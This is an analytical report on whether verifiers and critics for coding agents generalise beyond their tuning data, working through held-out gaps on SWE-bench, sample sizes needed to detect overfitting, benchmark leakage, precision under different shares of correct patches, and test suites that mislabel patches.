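Mohsin and colleagues took their training data from 230 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They then measured the resolve rate, with one attempt per issue, on four sets:

| Issues | Number | Untrained model | Final model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training issues | 230 | 33.9% | 45.7% | 11.8 |
| New issues, same repositories | 180 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
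| New issues, excluded repositories | 90 | 28.9% | 40.0% | 11.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 2.3% | 20.2% | 17.9 |

The final model's resolve rate is 5.7 points lower on issues from the excluded repositories than on the training issues. Before training, the model's resolve rate was already 5.0 points lower on the same excluded issues, so most of the gap evidently exists because those issues are harder. Overfitting could explain the remaining 0.7 points.

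The remainder amounts to about half an issue. After training, the model resolved 105 of the 230 training issues, up from 78, and 36 of the 90 issues from excluded repositories, up from 26. At the rate of improvement on the training issues, it would have resolved about 10.6 more of the 90, instead of 10 more.

Both models score 4.4 points lower on the 90 issues from excluded repositories than on the 180 new issues from familiar ones, so there is no sign that training produced behaviour that works only in particular repositories. The whole 0.7-point shortfall appears between the training issues and new issues from the same repositories, which is where memorised fixes would show up.

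Mohsin and colleagues argue similarly, but they use the fine-tuned model as their baseline. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on the three sets by 8.3, 7.7 and 7.8 points. The fine-tuned model had already trained on the 230 issues, though, so any overfitting at that stage would be in the baseline and cancel out of these gains. Using the untrained model as the baseline avoids this problem.

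Subtracting one gap from the other assumes that training adds the same number of points to easy and hard issues. Training might instead multiply the odds of success, meaning the ratio of resolved to unresolved issues, by the same factor. The choice of scale makes little difference here. The odds rose by a factor of 1.64 on both the training issues and the excluded repositories, so no gap remains on the odds scale.

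Besides difficulty, the untrained model's score may also have fallen because its pretraining data held more code from the training repositories than from the excluded ones. The subtraction removes both effects, so the 0.7 points measure only what the later training added.

The method doesn't work on SWE-bench Pro. The full benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, and some of the problems could take an engineer days, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The 731 issues used here are the public part. The final model's resolve rate is 25.5 points lower on these issues than on its training issues, but the untrained model's is 31.6 points lower, so subtracting gives an overfitting of −6.1 points. This is probably because the untrained model's 2.3% resolve rate on the benchmark is a poor measure of how hard the issues are. Of its attempts, 39.4% ran into a formatting or context-length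 problem, against 25.7% after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning alone raised its resolve rate to 15.7%. Part of what the model learned was probably how to operate the tools on long tasks.

Faults in the benchmark also widen the raw gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, often because their tests reject correct patches. Some of the broken tasks must still be passable, since the best models now pass 80.3% of all 731.

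### How many issues it takes to detect a gap

The comparison between training issues and excluded repositories rests on 230 issues and 90 issues. For two independent sets, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.457 × 0.543/230 + 0.40 × 0.60/90) = 0.061, or 6.1 points.

The 5.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error. Even if the two sets were equally hard and the model had not overfitted, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

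Before collecting a held-out set, a developer can work out how large it must be. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That requires the true gap to be 2.8 times its standard error: 1.96 to pass the test for significance, and another 0.84 so that four measurements in five pass. With 230 and 90 issues, the smallest gap that meets the standard is 17 points. For two sets of equal size and scores near 50%, the number of issues needed in each is

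n = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25) / gap²

| True gap | Issues needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

If SWE-bench Verified were split into halves of 250 tasks, only gaps of 12.5 points or more would be reliably detectable, according to a calculation in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models.

Running the model several times on each issue reduces the noise in its score, but only the part that comes from randomness in the model's output. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. In that case, unlimited runs would remove two thirds of the variance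 in the score.

Repeating runs may help less with coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest results for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent resolved 34.4% of issues on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error for a single run on 500 randomly chosen issues is 2.1 points, so about half of the variance came from the runs and half from the issues. For that agent, no number of repeat runs would cut the 4,360 issues below roughly 2,200.

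Comparing two systems on the same issues requires much less testing, because the data noise largely cancels. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that about 9 runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. The noise doesn't cancel this way in a gap between tuning and held-out scores, because the two scores always come from different issues.

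Comparing against an untrained baseline reduces the standard error somewhat, because both models attempt the same issues within each set. The size of the reduction depends on how often the two models disagree, which Mohsin and colleagues don't report. In the most favourable case, the final model resolves every issue that the untrained one did, and the remaining difference of 0.7 points has a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval of about −7 to +8 points. The results therefore show no sign of overfitting to the training issues, but they are too imprecise to detect a moderate amount.

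Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formulas treat issues as independent, while issues from the same repository tend to be easy or hard together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this, and found that they tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions share passages. If the 90 issues came from five repositories with 18 issues each, and outcomes within a repository had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the 40.0% would rise from 5.2 to 7.0 points. Adding repositories would reduce that error considerably, but adding more issues from the same five would reduce it only a little.

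### The verifier's own gap

Resolve rates describe the patches the model writes. To examine it as a verifier, Mohsin and colleagues kept the issues fixed and varied where the wrong patches came from. All of the issues were new to the model. The table shows the percentage of wrong patches that the model's tests rejected:

| Source of the wrong patches | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
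| Operators used in training | 72 | 80 | 91 |
| Operators held out of training | 64 | 73 | 84 |
| A language model excluded from training | 58 | 68 | 79 |
| Natural errors by other repair systems | 51 | 62 | 74 |

The final model's rejection rate falls by 17 points from the familiar operators to natural errors, but the untrained baseline's falls by 21 points, even though it was not trained on any of the operators. This contradicts Mohsin and colleagues' claim that, because the issues stay the same, any decline reflects the change in the kind of error, not a change in difficulty. Natural errors are harder to catch, probably because a repair system's mistakes look more like a real fix than a reversed condition does.

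Measured in percentage points, training helped slightly more on natural errors (23 points) than on familiar operators (19 points), which would mean no overfitting to the operators. But it is just as reasonable to judge a verifier by the proportion of its mistakes that training removed. The share of wrong patches accepted fell from 28% to 9% on familiar operators, a 68% reduction, and from 49% to 26% on natural errors, a 47% reduction. The two sources in between had reductions of 56% and 50%. By this measure, the benefit shrinks steadily with distance from the training operators, as it would if the model had partly specialised in them. The data don't show which measure is right, so the table is compatible with either some overfitting or none.

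The 74% is also oddly low compared with the 87.4% of wrong patches that the final model rejected in a fixed collection, because Mohsin and colleagues describe those patches, too, as natural errors from several generators. In an appendix note, they instead link the 87.4% to the 91% for familiar operators. A mixture of the four sources can't explain the 87.4%. The untrained model rejected 70.0% of the wrong patches in the collection, a rate it would reach only on a mixture made up almost entirely of familiar operators. The fine-tuned model would reject at least 78% of such a mixture, but it rejected 73.0% of the wrong patches in the collection. The 74% covers only independent generators, while the collection may include some that resemble the policy. Mohsin and colleagues don't say whether it does.

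The choice between the two figures matters a great deal to anyone using such a verifier. Suppose one patch in ten is correct and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones. If it rejects 87.4% of wrong patches, 41% of the patches it accepts are correct, but if it rejects 74%, that share falls to 25%. The lower figure is the safer estimate for patches from an unfamiliar system.

### Why the patches must stay fixed

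Mohsin and colleagues have every version of the model judge the same fixed collection of patches, which they call a frozen bank. Otherwise, each version would judge patches it had written itself, and training changes those patches as well as the tests.

A stronger policy can raise or lower its verifier's scores. If it writes more correct patches, the verifier's precision rises even if the verifier is no better, but its wrong patches may also be harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models judge answers from generators of different strengths and found that stronger generators' errors were harder to detect. Weak generators contradicted themselves, which the verifier could notice, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake, so their wrong answers looked well constructed. A verifier's rejection rate could therefore fall from 80% to 75% as its policy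 improves, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

Swapping components is another way to separate the two effects. Mohsin and colleagues combined the untrained and the trained model in each role:

| Patches written by | Patches judged by | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 31.9% |
| Untrained model | Trained model | 36.5% |
| Trained model | Untrained model | 38.5% |
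| Trained model | Trained model | 43.0% |

The trained verifier adds 4.6 points with the untrained model's patches and 4.5 points with the trained model's. Its benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on using patches from the policy it trained with, though both policies come from the same base model.

### Narrow tuning data

The range of wrong patches used in training had a large effect on the gap. Mohsin and colleagues repeated the training with four sources of altered patches. They recorded how often the model's test ended up rejecting every altered patch for a training issue, and then how well the finished tests detected newly generated ones:

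| Source of altered patches in training | Training issues with every altered patch rejected | Detection of new altered patches |
|---|---|---|
| Operators only | 100% | 66% |
| A weak language model | 99% | 71% |
| A model from the policy's own family | 95% | 78% |
| A strong, separate language model | 88% | 85% |

The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them isn't strictly a generalisation gap. How the settings rank is still informative, because the one with a perfect tuning score did worst on held-out patches. Harder training data lowered the tuning score and raised the held-out score.

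A perfect score on a narrow source can also give a misleading guarantee. If a test rejects all *M* wrong patches drawn independently from one source, then with 95% confidence it would miss at most 1 − 0.05^(1/M) of that source's wrong patches. This guarantee does not extend to patches from other sources. The limit is 4.6% for the operators, with 64 patches, and 8.9% for the strong language model, with 32. The operators appear to produce the more reliable verifier only because the check used more patches.

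An older paper on bug detection, *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), describes a larger gap. Its detectors were over 90% accurate on artificial bugs, but less than 10% of their warnings about real repositories were right. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between artificial and real bugs, but some of it could come from comparing accuracy with precision, which is the share of warnings that are right. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of buggy code and 90% of correct code. Its warnings are right 90% of the time if half the test examples contain bugs, but only about 8% of the time if 1% do. A gap between two scores is therefore meaningful only if both use the same measure. If that measure is precision, the two sets also need the same share of wrong patches.

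### Telling the causes apart

| Pattern | Likely cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls on new issues from the same repositories, and the untuned model's hardly does | Memorised issues | Run the untuned model on both sets |
| The score holds on new issues from familiar repositories but falls on excluded ones, more than the untuned model's does | Repository habits | Rename the files and functions in familiar repositories and test again |
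| The score holds across issues but falls when wrong patches come from a new source | Narrow error sources | Keep the issues fixed, change only the source, and compare with the untuned model |
| Tuned and untuned models fall by about the same amount | Harder test data | Compare issues of similar difficulty, as judged by models that did not train on either set |
| The gap is less than about two standard errors | Noise | Add issues and repositories, then more runs |
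| There is no gap, but the score falls on newer or disguised issues | Leakage into both sets | Test on issues newer than every training cutoff |

A gap can have several of these causes at once, and some can offset each other. For example, if the held-out issues are 5 points easier than the training issues, a verifier that has overfitted by 5 points will show no gap. The difference in difficulty would still show up in the untuned model's scores, which would be 5 points higher on the held-out set.

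Comparison with the untuned model can't detect leakage that happened before tuning. Suppose the base model saw the developers' fixes for the whole benchmark in pretraining, which adds 10 points to its scores on both sets. The tuned and untuned models would both show a gap of zero, and all four scores would be too high. Leakage of this kind is likely on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each issue over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the developer's fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some issues. Near-duplicate patches in the tuning and held-out sets have a similar effect, since they raise the held-out score towards the tuning score.

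Disguising a repository tests for this kind of familiarity without requiring new issues. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes software that rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders definitions and rewrites the code around the bug, all without changing what the program does. With these changes, the resolve rates of three models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. The rate of a fourth model, tested only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage, fell by 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue caused almost none.

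The disguise might make the work harder, so the same experiment included 110 issues from after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The disguise had lowered that model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% to 35.6%, but the model resolved 17.3% of the newer issues with or without it. This supports familiarity as the explanation, though the sample is small. The model solved only 19 of the 110 issues, so a proportional drop would have been four or five issues, which chance could have hidden. These experiments tested models that write patches, but the same disguise would work for a verifier, which should give a patch the same score whatever the project's files are called.

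Development choices can also bias the scores on both sets. Mohsin and colleagues designed their method after studying all 500 issues. They also used results on SWE-bench Verified to justify the number of attempts per issue in training, where six attempts gave a resolve rate of 43.0% and sixteen gave 43.3%. They kept six attempts despite the slightly lower score, so this choice probably did little to inflate their results. The effect of studying all the issues beforehand is unknown, because it would raise scores on the training and held-out issues alike.

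## Do verifiers tuned on benchmarks work on the patches met in practice?

Most of the held-out sets described so far come from benchmarks, as do the tuning sets. In everyday use, developers change their requests halfway through, edit the agent's code and often have no tests for the behaviour they want. The mix of patches also differs, because researchers often balance correct and incorrect patches in their datasets. Two studies from March 2026 tested verifiers under more realistic conditions, and most of the verifiers did badly.

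### Labels from real pull requests

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained verifiers, which they call critics, on real sessions with OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. Their critic is a language model with 4 billion parameters that reads the agent's record and predicts success. A session can contain several requests, so they split each session into segments that run from a user's message to the point where the agent declares the work finished.

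These sessions have no hidden tests, so the labels come from what happened to the code afterwards. One label is whether the project merged the pull request, which is the proposal to add the change to its code. The other is code survival:

code survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the merged change / all lines in those commits

If a segment commits 40 lines and 30 of them remain in the merged change, its survival is 0.75.

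The merge and survival labels are both noisy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and users may undo the agent's changes or push their own fixes before the merge. Every segment linked to a pull request gets the same merge label, even if a later segment replaced its work. Survival assigns credit more precisely, but they treat it as a training signal and not as a measure of correctness. Users may delete correct code because their plans changed, and a bug survives if nobody notices it.

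The labels are also scarce. Of 151,837 segments, 6% have a merge label and 4% have a survival label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark every segment for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user complaint. They then trained some critics to predict these features along with the outcome.

The training set has 37,855 conversations and the test set has 386. The test conversations contain 1,547 segments with merge labels, 1,083 of which also have survival labels. The description of the split doesn't mention keeping repositories or users separate between the two sets, so the results may partly reflect training on the same projects.

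### Critics trained only on benchmark attempts

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained critics only on 4,238 attempts at issues from the SWE-Gym benchmark. They tested every critic on real outcomes and on 148 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each issue had eight attempts, including at least one success and one failure, because the choice of attempt makes no difference when all succeed or all fail.

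| Training | Real outcome predicted | AUC on that outcome | Best@8 on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | Merge | 0.48 | 45.6% |
| Benchmark data only | Survival | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Real outcomes | Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Real outcomes and features | Merge | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Real outcomes | Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real outcomes and features | Survival, success means all lines | 0.69 | 73.8% |
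| Real outcomes and features | Survival, success means at least half | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Real outcomes and features | Survival, as a number | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The benchmark-trained critics were no better than chance at predicting real outcomes. Wang and colleagues contrast this with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69 for critics trained on real data, but that range leaves out three such critics that scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Two of the critics trained on real data also did no better than random selection on SWE-bench. The best critic's gain of 15.9 points is only for the 148 issues where selection matters. Over all 500 issues, the critic raised the resolve rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

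OpenHands' announcement, *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), cites the AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58 as evidence that survival is a better training signal than merging. But each critic was tested on the label it was trained to predict, so survival may simply be easier to predict. Without the extra features, the two labels gave almost the same AUC.

The amount of training data might also explain some of the benchmark-trained critics' failure. Shum and colleagues found that Best@K could fall as K grew when a verifier had fewer than 5,000 training examples, and here it fell from 49.2% with two attempts to 45.6% with eight. The other critics also trained on about 150,000 real segments. But only 4,266 of those segments had survival labels, so the critic trained on survival without the features had about twice as many labels as the benchmark-trained one. Its AUC on survival was 0.65, compared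 with 0.45 for the benchmark-trained critic, which is a large difference for twice the data. Training another critic on 8,500 benchmark attempts would show how much the extra labels contributed.

### Recognising which model wrote the patch

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made four of the eight attempts at each issue and Claude Opus 4.5 made the other four. Wang and colleagues also tested the critics on each model's attempts separately. The table shows the gain over random choice in percentage points:

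| Critic | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival (all lines) and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival (as a number) and features | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The critic trained on survival alone improved results on Sonnet's attempts but worsened them on Opus's. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to one language model by relying on cues that don't carry over to another. They credit the features with preventing this. The evidence is suggestive, but each figure rests on at most 148 issues, so its standard error is about four points or more. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many of the training sessions used each model, and we would need to know that to call this overfitting to Sonnet.

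The last column also suggests that most of the best critic's gain comes from choosing between the models, not between individual patches. The critic gained 15.9 points when it chose among both models' attempts, but at most 3.9 when it chose among a single model's. The larger pool doesn't explain the difference, because the critic still gained 14.8 points with only four attempts drawn from both models. A critic that recognises the stronger model's style and always prefers it will beat random choice without judging any individual patch, and one that prefers the weaker model will do worse than random.

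This could explain why two critics with very different training both scored 45.6%. The comparison isn't exact, since the combined pool includes issues that one model always solved and the other never did. Counting how often each critic chose each model's patches would show whether the explanation is right. Until then, the gains within a single model's attempts are the safer guide for a developer who uses only one model.

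### How the share of correct patches changes precision

A verifier's precision can fall sharply in practice, even if it accepts the same shares of correct and wrong patches as it did on the benchmark, because correct patches are rarer in practice. Its precision is t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p)), where *t* and *f* are the shares of correct and wrong patches that it accepts and *p* is the share of candidates that are correct. This is the same formula as the limit given earlier for choosing from a large pool.

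In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 80% of correct patches and 13% of wrong ones has a precision of only 41% when a tenth of the patches are correct. If half of 1,000 patches are correct, the same verifier accepts 400 correct patches and 65 wrong ones, so its precision is 86%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 0.80/0.13, or about 6, so precision depends heavily on the odds before verification.

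Those odds vary widely between collections. *APPT* (2023) describes a set of 64,293 patches from repair tools, 98.6% of them wrong. Researchers later balanced the set with developers' fixes. The next table shows how the same hypothetical verifier performs on several mixtures of correct and wrong patches.

| Patches | Share correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced dataset | 50% | 86% |
| RepairLLaMA, a language model | 37% | 78% |
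| Ten classical repair tools | 16% | 53% |
| PraPR, an exhaustive search tool | 3.6% | 19% |
| The 64,293 tool-written patches | 1.4% | 8% |

Balanced training data isn't a mistake in itself, but precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. A developer can correct for this by measuring *t* and *f* on held-out patches, estimating *p* from a small labelled sample of patches from the system in use, and applying the formula. New verifiers still need this correction. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) tests a new verifier on 43,445 attempts at held-out issues, 66% of them successful. The verifier was 78% accurate, with a precision of 82%. It accepted 85% of successful attempts and 36% of failed ones, so if only one patch in ten were correct, its precision would be 21%. On the test issues from R2E-Gym, its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% it would have reached by accepting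 every attempt. The same model wrote all the training and test attempts, and Hu and Chong leave other models to future work.

The correction assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same on new patches, but they often change. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran PraPR, which tries every one-line edit it can make, on the Defects4J benchmark. It produced 1,311 patches that passed the tests, of which 47 were correct. They then tested ODS, the feature-based verifier of Ye and colleagues. On an older collection, 84% of the patches ODS accepted were correct, compared with only 6% on PraPR's patches. ODS's accuracy fell much less, from 89% to 80%, because nearly all of PraPR's patches were wrong and ODS rejected most of them.

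If ODS had kept its old acceptance rates, its precision would have fallen to about 34%, so the rarity of correct patches explains most of the drop. The rest came from ODS classifying patches less accurately. It accepted 18% of PraPR's wrong patches, up from 5%, and only 30% of the correct ones, down from 73%. Many of PraPR's edits replace one variable or method call with another of the same type, which leaves most of the features unchanged.

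A better split would have revealed part of this. The 5% came from a random split, whereas leaving out each repair tool in turn gave 20%, close to the 18% on PraPR's patches. But that test did not show that ODS would reject so many correct patches.

### Testing detectors on a natural mix of patches

In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six verifiers of the kind researchers call overfitting detectors. They used two existing collections of patches in which every repair tool had the same time and computing environment, so that the share of correct patches would match what a user of those tools would see. In one, ten classical tools had produced 819 patches, 129 of them correct, for 92 bugs. In the other, RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair, had produced 170 patches, 63 of them correct, for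 50 bugs. One detector, MIPI, crashed on more than half of the classical patches, so the main comparison covers the other five.

LLM4PatchCorrect was the most accurate on both collections. It shows a language model up to ten labelled patches that resemble the new one, then compares the probabilities the model gives to "correct" and "wrong" as the next word. Its accuracy fell from 0.80 on the classical patches to 0.62 on RepairLLaMA's. It accepted 45% of correct patches and 13% of wrong ones on the classical patches, compared with 37% and 23% on RepairLLaMA's.

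About half of the fall in accuracy comes from the different mix of patches. LLM4PatchCorrect is better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones, and RepairLLaMA's collection has fewer wrong patches. With unchanged acceptance rates, its accuracy would have been

0.37 × 0.45 + 0.63 × 0.87 = 0.71.

The remaining drop in accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.62, reflects LLM4PatchCorrect's worse judgement of the new patches. Its precision rose from 0.40 to 0.49, but would have reached 0.67 if it had accepted correct and incorrect patches at the same rates as before. Either measure alone would therefore be misleading. Rejecting every patch would have been 84% accurate on the classical patches and 63% accurate on RepairLLaMA's, slightly better than LLM4PatchCorrect on both.

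The detector scored better in its original evaluation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model* on 825 patches from 22 tools, holding out each tool in turn. It accepted 109 of the 179 correct patches and 62 of the 646 wrong ones, for a precision of 64%. The classical collection has a lower share of correct patches, which alone would have reduced precision to about 55%. Precision fell further, to 40%, because the detector was worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones in that collection.

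LLM4PatchCorrect's drop may come from its reliance on similar patches with known labels. In the original tests, its AUC was between 0.42 and 0.46 without these labelled examples and at least 0.77 with them, so nearly all of its skill came from the examples. In the case that Zhou and colleagues use to explain its success, the retrieved patch does the same thing as the patch being judged. Such matches were available because their split held out tools but not bugs. They may be rarer among patches from a new language model, though nobody has tested whether that caused the drop.

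### Can a detector beat random selection?

A developer with several candidate patches for a bug mainly wants to find a correct one quickly. Williams and colleagues therefore compare the detectors with a developer who inspects patches in random order. If a bug has *N* patches, *K* of them correct, the probability of finding at least one correct patch in *n* inspections is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

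where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that all *n* patches are wrong. The bug Closure-46 has ten patches, four of them correct. After four inspections, P is 1 − 15/210, or 93%, and after five it is 1 − 6/252, or 98%. The developer therefore needs five inspections to be at least 95% sure of finding a correct patch. Williams and colleagues call this number RS-95.

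A detector's count for a bug is the number of wrong patches it accepts, plus one for the correct patch. A detector fails on a bug if it rejects every correct patch. On Closure-46, LLM4PatchCorrect accepted at least one correct patch and no wrong ones, so its count is 1. Two other detectors accepted all six wrong patches, so their count is 7.

The classical tools produced a correct patch for 45 bugs. Random selection needed no more inspections than the detectors on 71% to 96% of these bugs. But for 16 of the 45, every patch was correct, so random selection always needed just one inspection and no detector could do better. The last column of the table excludes those 16 bugs.

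| Detector | Random selection at least as good, 45 bugs | Same, 29 bugs with correct and wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Code naturalness (how predictable a language model finds the code) | 32 (71%) | 16 (55%) |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 (76%) | 18 (62%) |
| Invalidator, which runs the patched program | 37 (82%) | 21 (72%) |
| A classifier trained on labelled patches | 38 (84%) | 22 (76%) |
| FIXCHECK, which runs the patched program | 43 (96%) | 27 (93%) |

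These counts also include ties. The naturalness detector needed fewer inspections than random selection for 13 of the 29 bugs, the same number for seven and more for nine.

The counting method also penalizes detectors, which explains some of random selection's apparent advantage. A detector's count assumes that the developer inspects every wrong patch it accepted before reaching a correct one, whereas RS-95 ignores the unluckiest 5% of random orders. A detector that accepted all ten patches for Closure-46 would have a count of 7, although a developer who inspected them in random order would need only five inspections for 95% confidence.

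Even so, the detectors' practical benefit was small. The median bug needed three inspections with random selection and with four of the five detectors. If a failure is counted as an inspection of every patch, the average was 8.5 inspections with the naturalness detector, 8.6 with Invalidator, 9.0 with RS-95, and more than ten with each of the other three detectors. On RepairLLaMA's patches, only Invalidator beat RS-95, by 2.90 inspections to 2.93. Most bugs have few patches, so a detector can save little effort, and one that discards the only correct patch for a bug adds more work than it saves on other bugs.

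LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 14 of the 29 bugs. On the other 15, it beat random selection on 11, tied on three and lost on one. The 14 failures come from applying the same threshold to every bug. A possible improvement is to use the same scores to rank the patches for each bug. The developer would then always have something to inspect, but whether this would beat random selection depends on how well the scores rank correct patches above incorrect ones for the same bug.

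### Overfitting, or a different target?

The benchmark-trained critics may not have overfit, because they learned to predict whether a patch passes tests, while Wang and colleagues graded them on whether people kept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much these two targets can differ. Maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by coding agents. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that the maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Some of these patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

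This difference alone would lower a good verifier's score but not reduce it to chance. Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 30 of those. A verifier that predicts the test results perfectly scores the 30 mergeable patches above the 40 that fail and the same as the 30 that pass but are not mergeable. Counting each tie as half, its AUC for merging is (40 + 15)/70, or 0.79.

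But real patches with labels are a selected group. A segment gets a merge label only if its work reached a pull request, and users probably discarded many outright failures before that point. If all the remaining patches would pass the tests, even a perfect predictor of test results would have an AUC of 0.5 on these labels. The results of 0.48 and 0.45 are therefore compatible with a critic that predicts test results fairly well. Noise in the labels can't be the whole explanation, because another critic reached 0.69 on the same survival labels.

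The features that Wang and colleagues recorded also suggest that the targets differ. On SWE-bench, attempts with insufficient testing succeeded 21 points less often than others, but in real sessions the difference was one point. Agents that kept repeating a failed action succeeded 20 points less often on SWE-bench but 6 points more often in real sessions. Random errors in the labels would shrink such differences but not reverse them. The targets still seem to overlap. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on segments whose code had survived completely, it resolved 50.4% of SWE-bench issues, against 46.2% for an agent fine-tuned on random segments.

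The benchmark-trained critic scored 45.6% on SWE-bench, where success means passing tests, as it did in the critic's training. Because the target was the same, the failure must come from something else, such as too little data, unfamiliar policies or a preference for the weaker model's style. Wang and colleagues don't report the critic's score on held-out SWE-Gym attempts, so we can't tell how much of the failure is verifier overfitting.

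The reply also doesn't apply to the detectors that Williams and colleagues tested, because they were built to recognise correct patches and the study graded them on correct patches. They perform worse because correct patches are rarer, the generators are unfamiliar, and the thresholds discard too many patches.

One experiment would distinguish between the two explanations for a critic's failure on real patches. A developer could take a few hundred patches from real sessions, including abandoned ones, and label each by whether it passes tests written for the request and by whether the project kept the code. If the critic predicts the test results well but does badly at predicting which code was kept, it has learned a different target. If it does badly on both, it has not generalized to the new patches.

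## Can the labels in the held-out set be wrong?

The experiment just described uses tests to label patches as correct or incorrect, as do most held-out sets in research on coding agents. A score on such a set measures how often the verifier's judgments match the test results. But tests accept some wrong patches, usually because no test runs the code that the patch breaks, and reject some correct ones, usually because a test requires a detail that the issue didn't mention.

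### Building patches with one suite and judging them with another

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how often patches pass one set of tests and fail another. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's description. A tool called KLEE generated the other, with inputs meant to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

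Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, were given only the instructor's tests and tried to edit each program until it passed those tests. GenProg found patches for 60% of the 778 programs, and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. Smith and colleagues then ran the KLEE tests on the patched programs. The median patch from either tool passed 75.0% of these tests, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. If the labels had been based on the tests used for repair, every one of these patches would have been labeled correct.

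In one assignment, students had to return the median of three integers. GenProg repaired a student's program using the six KLEE tests, and one of its patches returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests has such an input (2, 0, 1), and its third number happens to be the median, so the patch passes all six. The unpatched program failed one of the instructor's seven tests, but the patched program fails two, returning 8 for the input 6, 2, 8 and 2 for the input 8, 6, 2.

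Patches built with the KLEE tests generally did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. A patch's label therefore depends on which test suite is used to assign it.

Motwani, Soto and colleagues, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, repeated the experiment with four tools on 357 real bugs in Java projects. They generated the second suite from the developer's fixed version of each program, which also supplied the expected outputs. The share of patches that passed this suite completely was 13.8% for Par, 19.5% for TrpAutoRepair, 24.3% for GenProg and 46.1% for SimFix. (The paper's introduction gives the top figure as 41.6%, but the results for each tool support 46.1%.)

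The average patch still passed about 96% of the new tests, but the unpatched programs already passed 98.3%. A label based on the share of tests passed would rate most of the wrong patches as nearly perfect.

### When tests accept wrong patches

Most open issues come without a test for the fix, so several repair systems have a language model write one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) checked how reliable these tests are on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing both the patches and the tests, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did (33.0%).

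Ahmed and colleagues then let Claude revise the patches that had failed the generated tests. After revision, 22 more patches passed those tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. They didn't try to separate weak patches from weak tests, and some of the 14 may be correct patches that the hidden tests wrongly reject.

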